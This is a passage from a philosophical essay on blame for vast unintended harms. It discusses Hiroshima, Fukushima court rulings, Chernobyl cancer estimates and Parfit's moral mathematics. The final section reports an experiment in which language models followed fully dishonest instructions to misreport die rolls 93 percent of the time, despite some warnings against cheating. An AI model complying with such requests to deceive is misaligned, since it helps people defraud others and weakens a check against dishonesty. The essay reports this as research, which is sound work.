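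The people who used the word *shoah* most were also the ones who pursued the culprits. In 1950 Israel's parliament passed a law to punish Nazis and their collaborators, and the following year it set a day of remembrance for the Shoah. The court in Jerusalem sentenced Eichmann to death under the 1950 law.

### Who decided to bomb Hiroshima

Tonaki, Ichinose and colleagues introduce Anders in *Philosophy of Catastrophe* (2022) by asking whether an event like Hiroshima is "still an outcome of the decisions truly made by humans". The documents of 1945 show fairly clearly that Hiroshima was.

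That spring, a committee of officers and scientists under General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, met to pick targets. In May they recommended Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama and the arsenal at Kokura. They noted that Hiroshima had an army depot and a port, and that the surrounding hills would probably focus the blast and increase the damage. On 31 May a second committee, under the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, agreed to give no warning. Its members thought the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. Stimson took Kyoto off the list because of its temples and history.

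Groves drafted the order, and General Thomas Handy signed it on 25 July. The air force was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready. The first bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of the year.

These men chose a city and counted on its destruction to shock Japan into surrender. The deaths in the workers' houses were part of the plan, so the men intended them, even if everyone involved also wanted to end the war. Anscombe protested in 1956 when Oxford proposed to give Truman an honorary degree. According to Tonaki and colleagues, she held that people who decide to kill innocent human beings in order to achieve something else commit murder, whatever their goal. Someone who thinks such killing is not always murder can still accept her description of what these men chose.

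Truman is a harder case. On the day of the order he wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children. The historian Alex Wellerstein has argued that Truman may have believed Hiroshima was more or less a military base. If so, Truman neither intended nor foresaw the killing of a city full of civilians, but he was badly negligent, because he could have found out by asking. On 10 August he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. According to one cabinet member's diary, he told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Anders thought nobody could take in such a number, but Truman seems to have taken in at least some of it by then, four days after Hiroshima.

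Nagasaki comes closest to what Dupuy has in mind. Nobody in Washington made a separate decision to bomb it, since the July order already covered a second bomb, and Groves later said that Truman's only part was not to interfere. Officers on the island of Tinian brought the second flight forward by two days because they expected bad weather. The target was Kokura, but the crew could not see it through the smoke and haze, and flew on to Nagasaki. Poor visibility determined only which city's people would die, so it excuses nobody, just as the killer in Himmelreich's example can't excuse himself by saying that a machine picked his victim at random.

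### Whether the survivors saw a crime

Anders's picture of survivors without resentment has some support. Late in 1945, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent interviewers to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Between half and two thirds of interviewees described terror that had lasted for some time. Over a quarter said that the bomb's power and the science behind it had impressed them, and the interviewers heard admiration more often than anger.

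The interviewers worked for the United States, which had dropped the bomb and was now occupying Japan, and American censors kept criticism of the bombing out of the newspapers. The figures for anger are therefore almost certainly too low. The admiration also doesn't fit Anders's comparison with a tsunami, because people who admire the scientific skill behind a bomb know that somebody made it.

The Japanese government had named a culprit within days. On 10 August 1945 it protested through Switzerland that the Americans had broken international law.

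The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed about seventy-five survivors in Hiroshima in 1962 and published the results in *Death in Life*. Many told him that they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, and that the numbness had lasted. Many also felt guilty because they had run past people calling from under collapsed houses, or had survived when a child or a parent had not. Some were bitter about the American doctors who examined survivors for research without treating them, and felt that they had become guinea pigs. So a survivor who didn't mention the culprits to a German visitor in 1958 may have been numb or too busy blaming herself, and her silence doesn't show that she thought of the bomb as a natural disaster like an earthquake.

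Nagai Takashi is a better example of what worries Dupuy. He was a Catholic radiologist in Nagasaki whose wife died in the bombing. The bomb exploded over Urakami, the Catholic quarter, and killed perhaps 8,000 of its 12,000 Catholics. In November 1945 Nagai spoke at a memorial Mass beside the ruined cathedral. He reminded the mourners that the plane's original target had been another city, and suggested that God had chosen Urakami as a pure lamb, to burn on his altar for the sins of the whole war. He called this sacrifice *hansai*, a burnt offering, which is also what "holocaust" originally meant.

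Nagai was describing a disaster that someone had willed, not a natural one, but his account left out both the Americans and the Japanese leaders. The philosopher Takahashi Shinji later attacked it for absolving them. The account must have comforted people who had lost everything. It is also close to what Malagrida told the people of Lisbon, except that Nagai described the dead as innocent. Many Catholics in Nagasaki changed their view after Pope John Paul II visited Japan in 1981 and said in Hiroshima that war is the work of man.

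A 1952 inscription on the cenotaph in Hiroshima's peace park asks the dead to rest in peace, because the error will not happen again. The Japanese sentence has a verb for repeating the error but no subject. This is ordinary in Japanese, but readers immediately wanted to know who had made the error. Radhabinod Pal, an Indian judge who had voted to acquit every defendant at the Tokyo war crimes trial, visited that November and objected that the Japanese had not dropped the bomb. Saika Tadayoshi, the professor who wrote the inscription, answered that the subject was all of humanity. In 2005 a young right-wing activist attacked the word for "error" with a chisel.

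Saika's reading resembles anthropodicy and has the same weakness that Anders criticized in the phrase "suicide of humanity". The quarrel at least shows that people in Hiroshima were thinking about blame, as does the carved promise not to repeat what happened, which would make no sense after a tsunami.

In 1955, three years before Anders arrived, Shimoda Ryuichi and four other survivors sued the Japanese state. They sought compensation from their own government because Japan had given up all such claims against the United States in the peace treaty of 1951. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the claim in December 1963 because individuals had no right to compensation under international law. But the judges also found that the bombings had broken the law of war as it stood in 1945, because they were indiscriminate attacks on undefended cities and caused needless suffering. The state's lawyers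 had argued against this, although the government had made the same accusation in August 1945.

Anders was probably right that few of the survivors he met hated Americans, but he was wrong to conclude that they had lost sight of the people responsible.

### The emperor's question

Dupuy treats the emperor's question of December 1941, whether the war was his will, as a sign of the power that situations have in Japanese culture. But the question is rhetorical, and means something like "this is certainly not what I wanted". The emperor's grandfather had used the same phrase when he declared war on Russia in 1904. The emperor also opens the 1941 declaration by declaring war on the United States and Britain in the first person, and then blames them for leaving Japan no choice. This is ordinary self-justification, and it is not peculiar to Japan. In 1915 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, told his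 people that before God and history his conscience was clear, because he had not wanted the war.

The political scientist Maruyama Masao, whose thesis Dupuy takes from Nakagawa's book, was far more critical than one would guess from the lecture. In a 1949 essay on Japan's wartime leaders, he went through the records of the Tokyo trial and was struck by how many defendants claimed they had personally been against it all. Their two main excuses were that things had already gone too far when the matter reached them and that it had not been within their authority. A prosecutor asked Koiso Kuniaki, a general who became prime minister in 1944, why he had kept accepting high office under policies he said he had opposed. Koiso replied that it was the Japanese way to support a national policy once it was settled, whatever one's own opinion. Maruyama contrasted this with Hermann Göring, who at Nuremberg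 claimed full responsibility for the annexation of Austria.

Maruyama called this arrangement a "system of irresponsibilities". Ministers acted in the emperor's name, and the emperor normally approved whatever they had agreed on, so each could feel that somebody else had made the decision. This is close to what Arendt would call rule by nobody. Maruyama thought it had ruined his country, and he wanted Japanese citizens to learn to say that they had decided something. In fairness to Dupuy, Maruyama did argue in a 1972 essay that Japanese writers had since ancient times tended to describe history as coming about by its own momentum. Nakagawa may have had that side of his work in mind.

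Even the 1949 essay perhaps overstates the contrast between the Japanese and German defendants. The men in Tokyo were trying to avoid hanging, while Göring probably had little hope of avoiding it. Eichmann, as much a product of Germany as Göring, made the same excuse in Jerusalem that Koiso had made in Tokyo, which suggests that the excuse has more to do with being on trial than with nationality.

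A system can produce decisions even if nobody in it feels that he has decided. The Japanese emperor and his ministers met on 1 December 1941 and agreed on war, when the fleet was already at sea. They may have been reluctant, and some expected to lose, but they intended to attack.

### What the managers at Fukushima heard

In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament (NAIIC) reported on the Fukushima nuclear accident. In the report's English summary, the chairman, Kurokawa Kiyoshi, wrote that the earthquake and tsunami were natural disasters but the accident was "profoundly manmade" and "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". According to the commission, the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power.

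Kurokawa then blamed Japanese cultural habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority, and added that other Japanese in the same positions might well have done the same. The American political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to answer for it. Arendt had made the same point about a burglar who defends himself by citing crime statistics.

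The court records are more useful here than cultural explanations. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research body forecast that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a kind that causes large tsunamis, could strike anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, with about a 20 percent chance of one in the next thirty years. No such earthquake was on record off Fukushima. According to the Tokyo High Court's judgment of June 2025, Cabinet Office officials who read the draft would have preferred the forecast not to appear, but settled for an added warning about the limits of the data. In 2003 the research body graded its confidence in the place and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

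In February 2008 TEPCO's senior managers, including the president, saw a slide showing that the expected height of a tsunami at the plant had been revised from 5.5 metres to 7.7 or more. The minutes record no instructions, and the High Court found that the meeting had settled nothing about tsunamis. People inside the company called these meetings *gozen kaigi*, or "conferences in the imperial presence", the same name given to the conferences at which Japan decided on war.

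On 10 June 2008 the company's engineers told Muto Sakae, then deputy head of the nuclear division, that they had calculated a wave could reach 15.7 metres if the forecast was right. The buildings of the four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres high, so the water there would be more than 5 metres deep. A wall would have to be about 10 metres tall to keep it out without other measures. The figure astonished everyone in the room. The engineers admitted that the forecast gave no clear grounds for expecting such an earthquake off Fukushima, but said that it could not be ruled out scientifically and that the plant would not pass its safety review unless they took it into account. In a survey a few years earlier, seismologists had on average given the forecast a weight of 0.6, slightly more than they gave the opposite view. Two other nuclear operators were already making preparations that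 assumed the forecast was correct.

Muto asked sensible questions about the probabilities and the permits for a breakwater, but made no decision. By early August the plan was to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast, then build whatever its findings required. Nothing had come of this plan when the tsunami struck in March 2011.

### What the courts said was foreseeable

Public prosecutors twice declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel overruled them. In 2016 court-appointed lawyers charged Muto, his colleague Takekuro Ichiro and the former chairman, Katsumata Tsunehisa, with negligence. The charge covered 44 deaths, mostly of elderly patients who did not survive the evacuation, and injuries to 13 people in the explosions. The executives replied that they had relied on the staff responsible for safety. Takekuro told the court that it was hard to handle matters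 so "uncertain and obscure", according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*.

The district court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024. The Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), roughly "a case of professional negligence causing death and injury", was the final decision, issued in March 2025. The judges accepted that the figure of 15.7 metres existed and that the executives had heard of the problem. But they did not think the forecast behind it was solid enough to make anyone aware of a "realistic possibility" of such a wave, since its authors had graded it low and neither regulators nor local governments had fully adopted it. The Japan Times (2025) noted that the trial ended with no one held criminally responsible for the accident.

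The prosecution could not prove that the company would have finished a sea wall in time, so it argued that the executives should have shut down the plant. The judges reasoned that a drastic precaution calls for a firm warning, and that a company with a legal duty to supply electricity can't switch off its reactors on a vague one. This is a reasonable answer to the prosecution's argument, but the courts decided only whether the executives were criminals for keeping the reactors running, and not whether they had done anything wrong at all.

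One of the judges, Kusano Koichi, said so in a separate opinion. He voted to acquit, but he thought TEPCO had a duty to report the figure of 15.7 metres to the government at once. The regulator could then have ordered protective measures. Reactors in Japan had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and the plant's reactors would not have passed until the work was done, so all of them might have been shut down when the wave came. He admitted that nobody could be sure the regulator would have acted. But he thought that if the prosecution had charged the failure to report, a court could at least have considered whether it was criminal negligence.

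TEPCO's shareholders brought a separate case, which did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under Japanese law, a nuclear operator must compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, but its directors owe the company money only if they were at fault. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, about 100 billion dollars at the time. The court considered the forecast reliable enough to act on and found that prompt measures would very probably have prevented the accident. The High Court overturned the award in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the presiding judge said the company should have respected the forecast, but that the wave was "not foreseeable" to the degree that would have obliged the directors to start building defences.

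The shareholders' lawyer, Kawai Hiroyuki, said they would appeal. According to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, he complained that nobody can now be liable for neglecting safety, because nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis even today. He exaggerates, since a director who ignored a well-supported forecast could still lose. But if, under this ruling, only a firm warning creates a duty, a company with a shaky one may be legally safer asking for another study than finding out quickly.

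In June 2022 the Supreme Court also cleared the state, ruling by three votes to one that it owed the evacuees nothing. The court reasoned that a wall the regulator might have ordered on the basis of the forecast would probably not have stopped the real wave, which was larger and came over the site from another side. Lower courts have followed the ruling since. 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that in September 2026 an Osaka court awarded some of 221 evacuees a total of about 90 million yen from TEPCO and nothing from the state. Danaher would recognise a retribution gap here, since the company pays compensation but no person has been found guilty, although no robot was involved.

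The wave that drowned some 18,000 people along the coast was a natural evil, though poor planning may have added to the toll. The meltdown was not a natural evil, but nobody intended it and there is no good evidence that anyone at TEPCO expected it, so Dupuy is right that it came from competent people trying to supply electricity. The courts have found no negligence that the law can punish. Morally, though, it is hard to say that the managers did what they should have done with a figure that had shocked everyone in the room. They could reasonably wait for better science before building a wall 10 metres high, but they had much less excuse for keeping the figure from the regulator while they waited. TEPCO had it by April 2008 and reported it on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

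## Chernobyl and the deaths that cannot be named

The case against the Fukushima executives covered 44 deaths, and the lawyers who brought it could name each of the dead. Nobody can draw up such a list for Chernobyl. On 26 April 1986, operators at this Soviet nuclear power station, in what is now northern Ukraine, lost control of a reactor during a test. Explosions wrecked the building, and for about ten days radioactive material escaped and spread over the northern hemisphere. Dupuy, whose lecture misdates the accident to August, uses it to illustrate how evil has come apart from intentions. He is struck that experts have put the number of deaths at anything from 40 to 400,000, all in good faith. (The English version has 40,000 instead of 40.)

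*Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), a review by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, attributes the accident to improper operation of a reactor with design flaws. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp for their part in it. None of them wanted anyone to die, but negligence doesn't require that. Explaining the accident is much easier than saying how many deaths they and the reactor's designers should answer for.

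### The victims doctors could identify

Two workers died from their injuries almost at once. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, which is caused by very large doses of radiation, and 28 of them died within four months. Few other things cause the same symptoms, so UNSCEAR has essentially no doubt that radiation killed these 28.

Cancer is different, because no test can tell a tumour caused by radiation from any other tumour. Researchers can only look for more cases than expected, and they found them in the thyroid, a gland that absorbs iodine. By 2005 more than 6,000 people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident had developed thyroid cancer, which is normally very rare in children, and 15 had died of it. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial share of the cases to milk containing radioactive iodine. The authorities could have kept children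 from drinking that milk but did not act promptly, so many of these cancers came from negligence, even if no doctor could be certain about any one child.

UNSCEAR finds no persuasive evidence that other cancers increased among the general public. The fallout may have caused no such cancers, or it may have caused thousands that nobody can detect among the millions with other causes.

### Multiplying small doses by many people

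Researchers usually use the *linear no-threshold model* to estimate what they can't observe. It assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the radiation dose, however small the dose. They measure doses in sieverts (Sv) or thousandths of a sievert (mSv). An average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources, and a CT scan typically adds about 10 mSv. Most of what researchers know about the size of the risk comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received their doses all at once.

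If the model is right, the number of deaths depends only on the total dose, however many people share it. A thousand people who receive 1 Sv each have the same *collective dose* as a million who receive 1 mSv each, 1,000 person-sieverts. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, takes a risk figure of 0.057 cancer deaths per person-sievert from a report by the US National Academy of Sciences. At that rate, the radiation would cause about 57 deaths in either group. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* gives an older international figure of 5 percent per sievert, which would mean 50 deaths.

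One can do the same calculation for the accident using UNSCEAR's estimates of the doses people received up to 2005. The last column shows each collective dose multiplied by 0.057.

| Group | People | Average dose | Collective dose (person-Sv) | Expected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers | 530,000 | 117 mSv | 61,200 | 3,500 |
| Evacuees | 115,000 | 31 mSv | 3,600 | 200 |
| Residents of contaminated areas | 6.4 million | 9 mSv | 58,900 | 3,400 |
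| Others in Belarus, Ukraine and parts of Russia | 92 million | 0.7 mSv | 66,100 | 3,800 |
| Most of the rest of Europe | 500 million | 0.3 mSv | 130,000 | 7,400 |

That makes about 18,000 deaths. The people in the last row received about as much radiation from Chernobyl in twenty years as they get from nature in six weeks, but they account for more deaths than any other row because there are so many of them.

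Gronlund adds the doses people will receive after 2005 and the doses from fallout outside Europe, which brings the total to 465,000 person-sieverts. Multiplying this by 0.057 gives about 27,000 deaths, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000. To account for the years after 2005, she increases everyone's dose by a quarter, even though the clean-up workers had received nearly all of theirs by 1990, according to UNSCEAR. Correcting this would lower the estimate by about 900 deaths, which is small compared with the range.

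### Where the figure of 4,000 came from

The best-known figure is much lower. In September 2005 a news release, WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), announced that "up to 4000 people could eventually die" of radiation from the accident, and promised "definitive answers". It presented the conclusions of the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The figure combined about 50 emergency workers and nine children who had already died with 3,940 expected deaths from cancer and leukaemia. It covered only the roughly 600,000 people with the highest doses: 200,000 clean-up workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. The release called the figure a total in its first sentence and explained its limited coverage further down.

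The Chernobyl Forum (2005) was more careful in the digest it published at the same time. It warned that nobody could reliably give a precise number of fatal cancers. For the five million people in other contaminated areas, it said only that cancer deaths might rise by less than one percent. Gronlund points out that about a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, which makes a million deaths among five million people, and one percent of a million is 10,000. A reader who didn't do this calculation wouldn't have known that the additional deaths in these areas might be more than twice the number in the headline.

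The following year the World Health Organization published the Forum's full health report, which put the number for these people at 5,000, bringing the total to 9,000. In April 2006 Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues also estimated that there would be about 16,000 deaths across forty European countries by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. According to Gronlund, that estimate leaves out the clean-up workers. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, a briefing on the study from IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, shows that the figures of 4,000 and 9,000 both come from a 1996 paper by Cardis and others, so the larger number had been in print for nine years when the news release led with the smaller one.

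### Dupuy's charge

Dupuy accuses the officials of conjuring away "a forest of corpses". He accepts the model for the sake of argument and says that if the Forum used it for 600,000 people, it should have used it for everybody else too. That gives tens of thousands of deaths. But nobody can tell any particular woman with leukaemia that Chernobyl caused it, only that Chernobyl slightly raised her chance of getting it. Dupuy says that because these dead cannot be named, the official view is that they do not exist.

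This is a largely fair complaint about the news release, but not about the official literature as a whole. Five years before Dupuy spoke in Tokyo, two publications from the WHO and its cancer agency had given estimates for people beyond the 600,000, and the IARC briefing says that the number of cancers is "expected to be large in absolute terms".

He is also only partly right about why nobody has found these deaths. He says that studying people with low doses would have required exorbitant resources, which the collapsing Soviet Union did not have. Money might have helped for the six million people in the contaminated areas. About 1.3 million of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance would make that number vary by around 1,000, so a perfect study could perhaps detect another 3,400 deaths. But of the 500 million people elsewhere in Europe, about 100 million would die of cancer anyway,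 and chance would make that number vary by about 9,000 either way. Researchers could not distinguish the 7,400 extra deaths from that variation even if they had an identical Europe without fallout to compare.

Dupuy makes a better point about the words "radiation exposure", which officials carefully attached to their low figures. The WHO release calls the effect on mental health "the largest public health problem created by the accident" and describes a "paralyzing fatalism" among people who believed they were doomed. It treats this partly as a problem of information. But someone who drank himself to death because he expected to die of radiation was also a victim of Chernobyl. The prosecution in the Fukushima case counted patients who did not survive the evacuation, without having to show that radiation had harmed them.

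### Why the radiation committee refuses to do the sum

UNSCEAR publishes the doses but decided not to use models to project numbers of deaths among people with low doses, because of "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions". The evidence that radiation causes cancer in adults is good above about 100 mSv, but the committee found nothing conclusive at much smaller doses. It also worries that the public will confuse a calculated number with identified cases, such as the workers who survived acute radiation syndrome, each of whom is "known by name". The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, likewise recommended in 2007 against calculating cancer deaths from a collective dose made up of trivial individual doses.

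But adding up doses to get a collective dose makes sense only if the risk is proportional to the dose. If the risk instead rose with the square of the dose, the 1,000 people with 1 Sv each would still suffer 57 deaths, while the million people with 1 mSv each would suffer only 0.057, a thousand times fewer. If cells can fully repair the damage from a small dose, the million people would suffer no deaths.

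The physicist Georges Charpak, whom Dupuy cites in the French text, gave a reason to expect a straight line. He argued that radiation does the same kind of damage to cells as the spontaneous accidents that already cause most cancers. A small dose therefore adds a little to a large amount of existing damage, and over such a short stretch almost any curve looks straight. This appealing argument assumes that the damage simply adds up, and it doesn't establish how steep the line is. Newer evidence comes from a 2023 study of some 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, in which David Richardson and colleagues found that cancer deaths rose with dose even among workers who had received less than 100 mSv in all, though that is still far from 0.3 mSv.

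Refusing to give a number is therefore defensible as science, but many people take silence to mean zero. Someone who thought the model had an even chance of being right, and that otherwise such doses did no harm, should expect about half as many deaths as it predicts. She has no more reason to write down zero than 27,000. A large total doesn't have to frighten anyone if officials also explain the risk to each person. By the calculation above, the average European outside the former Soviet Union has an extra chance of about 1 in 68,000 of dying of cancer because of Chernobyl, on top of an ordinary chance of about 1 in 5. The IARC briefing gives both the number of deaths and the reasons for calm.

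### The model's standing in 2026

The United States is reconsidering how much weight its rules should give to such small risks. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that American nuclear operators must stay below fixed dose limits and also keep reducing doses until they are "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The second requirement follows from the linear model. If every dose carries some risk, a plant should reduce even doses already under the limit when it can do so cheaply.

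In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, to reconsider both the linear model and the ALARA rule. In July 2026 the agency proposed removing ALARA from its regulations, arguing that the rule was too subjective and that relying on the model at very low doses made operators too cautious. It estimated that the change would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The dose limits would stay the same, and *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency would keep the linear model but apply it more narrowly. Later that month, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA and that the NRC expected to finish its rule within months.

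Suppose that, without ALARA, ten million people each receive an extra hundredth of a millisievert a year. Their collective dose is 100 person-sieverts, and the linear model predicts that each year of exposure will cause five or six fatal cancers. Cancer registries could not detect so small an increase. If the model exaggerates the danger at such doses, these deaths may not occur. But a regulator that isn't sure of this, and drops the precaution because each person's risk is so small, makes a mistake that philosophers know well.

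### Parfit's two mistakes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit described this mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two years before the accident. One chapter lists five "mistakes in moral mathematics", and Dupuy thinks the nuclear experts made two of them.

One mistake is to ignore very small chances. Most of us can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody by accident, but in Parfit's example, a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Parfit adds that small chances also matter when there are many of them. Suppose that a reactor has 1,000 components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, and that there are 400 such reactors. There would be a catastrophe about every two and a half days, although each engineer could truthfully say that the part he had designed was very unlikely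 to fail.

The other is to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns up the current on one victim a thousand times, until the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button once, which turns up the current on every victim by one thousandth of that amount. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of them can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, so each torturer can say that he has hurt nobody.

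Dupuy treats both as versions of the ancient paradox of the heap. One extra hair doesn't stop a man from being bald, yet a man with enough hairs isn't bald. The comparison fits the torturers quite well, but it doesn't fit Chernobyl. If the linear model is right, the fallout did no harm to nearly everyone in Europe, but about 18,000 people have developed or will develop a fatal cancer because of it. Each person's chance of being one of them was very small, so this is a case of Parfit's first mistake, not the second.

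Dupuy therefore goes too far when he calls the Chernobyl dead "statistical, virtual deaths". Deaths can be real even when we don't know who the victims are. The directors who saved money on a sensor for their self-driving cars were to blame for about six deaths a year, although nobody could tell which six. Dupuy also says that deciding whether to count the Chernobyl deaths is an ethical choice. We do make ethical choices about what to publish and how much caution to require when the science is uncertain, but whether low doses of radiation kill people is a factual question.

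### A collective that chooses

Dupuy bases his own solution on how people talk about elections. In a national vote, he says, it is almost certain that no single ballot changes the result, yet the result is only the sum of the ballots. People get around this puzzle by talking as though the electorate were one person who had thought the matter through. His example is the French referendum of September 1992 (he misdates it to 1991) on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. About 51 percent voted yes, and commentators said that the French people, in their wisdom, had accepted Europe while warning those who wanted to go too fast. Dupuy admits that this collective person is a fiction, but thinks it solves the moral problem of who is responsible. If people may talk this way, he argues, they may also say that the Chernobyl catastrophe is responsible for tens of thousands of deaths.

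The fiction is doubtful even for the referendum. The ballot offered no way to vote for Europe with a warning attached, and the 49 percent who voted no were presumably not trying to accept the treaty, even cautiously. The result was binding on everyone because of a rule, agreed beforehand, that the majority would decide.

It fits Chernobyl even less well. In an election many people act together to produce one result, so it is hard to say how responsibility should be divided among them. At Chernobyl a fairly small number of people designed or ran the reactor, but there were many victims, and inventing a collective person who chose the outcome doesn't help to count them. Dupuy ends up making the catastrophe itself responsible, but a catastrophe can be responsible only in the sense that a storm is responsible for a fallen tree. This is an odd position for someone who objects to describing crimes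 as natural disasters, because it places no blame on the Soviet officials who left the milk on sale.

Parfit has simpler answers. He treats voting as another case of small chances. If a vote has one chance in a hundred million of deciding an election, and the result affects 200 million people, then the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit to one of them. For cases where no one person makes a difference, he describes two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman changed whether the man died, but they killed him together and both are to blame. We can blame them both without treating the pair as a third agent.

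By the same reasoning, we can hold someone responsible for the Chernobyl deaths without identifying the victims. A person who exposes 600 million others to a small risk is responsible for the number of deaths he should expect, just as he would be if he fired into a crowd with his eyes shut. A government could make a nuclear operator pay for the expected deaths through a fund for cancer care. Paying patients individually would be pointless, because among Europeans with the lowest doses the accident would cause fewer than one in 10,000 cancer deaths.

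The fiction is perhaps more useful when many people also cause the harm, as when motorists harm the climate. But motorists, unlike a company, have no procedure for making joint decisions, so no one can answer on their behalf when "the motorist" is blamed.

### What a count of small AI harms would need

Chatbots also reach hundreds of millions of people, so a very small risk to each user could mean thousands of injuries. To estimate these injuries as Gronlund does, researchers would need a measure of exposure to replace the sievert and an estimate of the harm each unit causes. They would also need reason to believe that this estimate holds for light users as well as heavy ones.

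OpenAI has published some of the data such a count would need. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people. But many of them would have been suicidal without a chatbot, and some may be alive because of one. The total therefore doesn't show how many people chatbots harmed, just as the total number of cancers in Europe doesn't show how many Chernobyl caused.

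An experiment that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported in 2025 comes closer to a study of dose and effect. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and asked about loneliness and emotional dependence. People who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

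AI companies have one advantage over the scientists who studied Chernobyl, which is that they can randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Suppose that one person in 1,000 seriously self-harms each year, and that a new version of a chatbot adds one case for every 100,000 users. Among a billion users, that would be 10,000 more people. To detect the difference reliably, the company would need about 180 million people in each group. No hospital could run a trial that large, but a company with a billion users could. It would also have to find out what happened to people after their conversations ended, which companies mostly don't know.

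Even then, it might be wrong to add up the cases. Collective dose is a usable measure partly because one person's cancer does not cause anyone else's. But a false belief that someone picks up from a chatbot can spread to people who have never used one, and in accounts of accumulative risk like Kasirzadeh's, the damage comes mainly from such harms making one another worse. A count of the users harmed would miss that damage.

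## How people and courts assign blame when machines do harm

Dupuy thinks that when a harm is immense and nobody intended it, people come to see it as a kind of natural disaster. Experiments on blame mostly suggest that people instead look for a person who caused the harm. They seem to turn to God or fate mainly when they can't find one.

### Looking for a culprit

For a 2010 paper on why people blame God for suffering, the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people read a story about a family whose picnic in a valley is interrupted by a sudden flood. In some versions the flood only ruins the lunch, and in others the whole family drowns. Some readers were also told that a dam worker had caused the flood. Readers were most inclined to attribute the flood to God when the family died and the story mentioned no human culprit. Gray and Wegner also found that belief in God was more common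 in American states where people suffered more, even after allowing for income and education.

The comparison of states is weak evidence, because people who suffer may turn to religion for comfort rather than to blame anyone. The story is better evidence, because every reader read about the same flood, with or without the dam worker. But seeing God's hand in a death is not quite the same as blaming God for it, and none of the readers had lost a family themselves. If the result holds outside the laboratory, it is a problem for Dupuy's view, because Hiroshima, Chernobyl and Fukushima all involved people who could be blamed, as the dam worker could.

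People don't require wicked intentions to assign blame either. In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In one, the chairman approved a new programme that would raise profits and harm the environment, saying he didn't care about the environment. Of those who heard this story, 82 percent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. The other story was the same except that the programme would help the environment, and only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally.

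Strictly speaking, the chairman foresaw the harm but didn't intend it, so most people were using the word "intentional" loosely. They clearly did not think that aiming only at profit excused him. The experiment doesn't test how they would judge a chairman who didn't know about the harm, because this one was told of it before he decided.

### Cheating through a machine

A machine can also make it easier for people to do wrong. In Nature in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they made the report themselves. Among those who had a program report for them, about 75 percent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for it, but no more than 16 percent were when they only had to set a goal on a scale from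 accuracy to profit.

Someone who chose profit never had to write down a false number, so he could tell himself that he had only expressed a preference, though he had a fair idea what the program would do with it. Lawyers would say that he foresaw the lie, and since the lie was how he got the money, it is hard to deny that he intended it.

In further studies, participants gave instructions in ordinary language to another person or to a language model. When the instructions about die rolls were fully dishonest, the models complied 93 percent of the time and the people who received them 42 percent. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat in this way reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Delegating to a model therefore weakened two obstacles to cheating, the first person's reluctance to lie and the second person's reluctance to lie for him.

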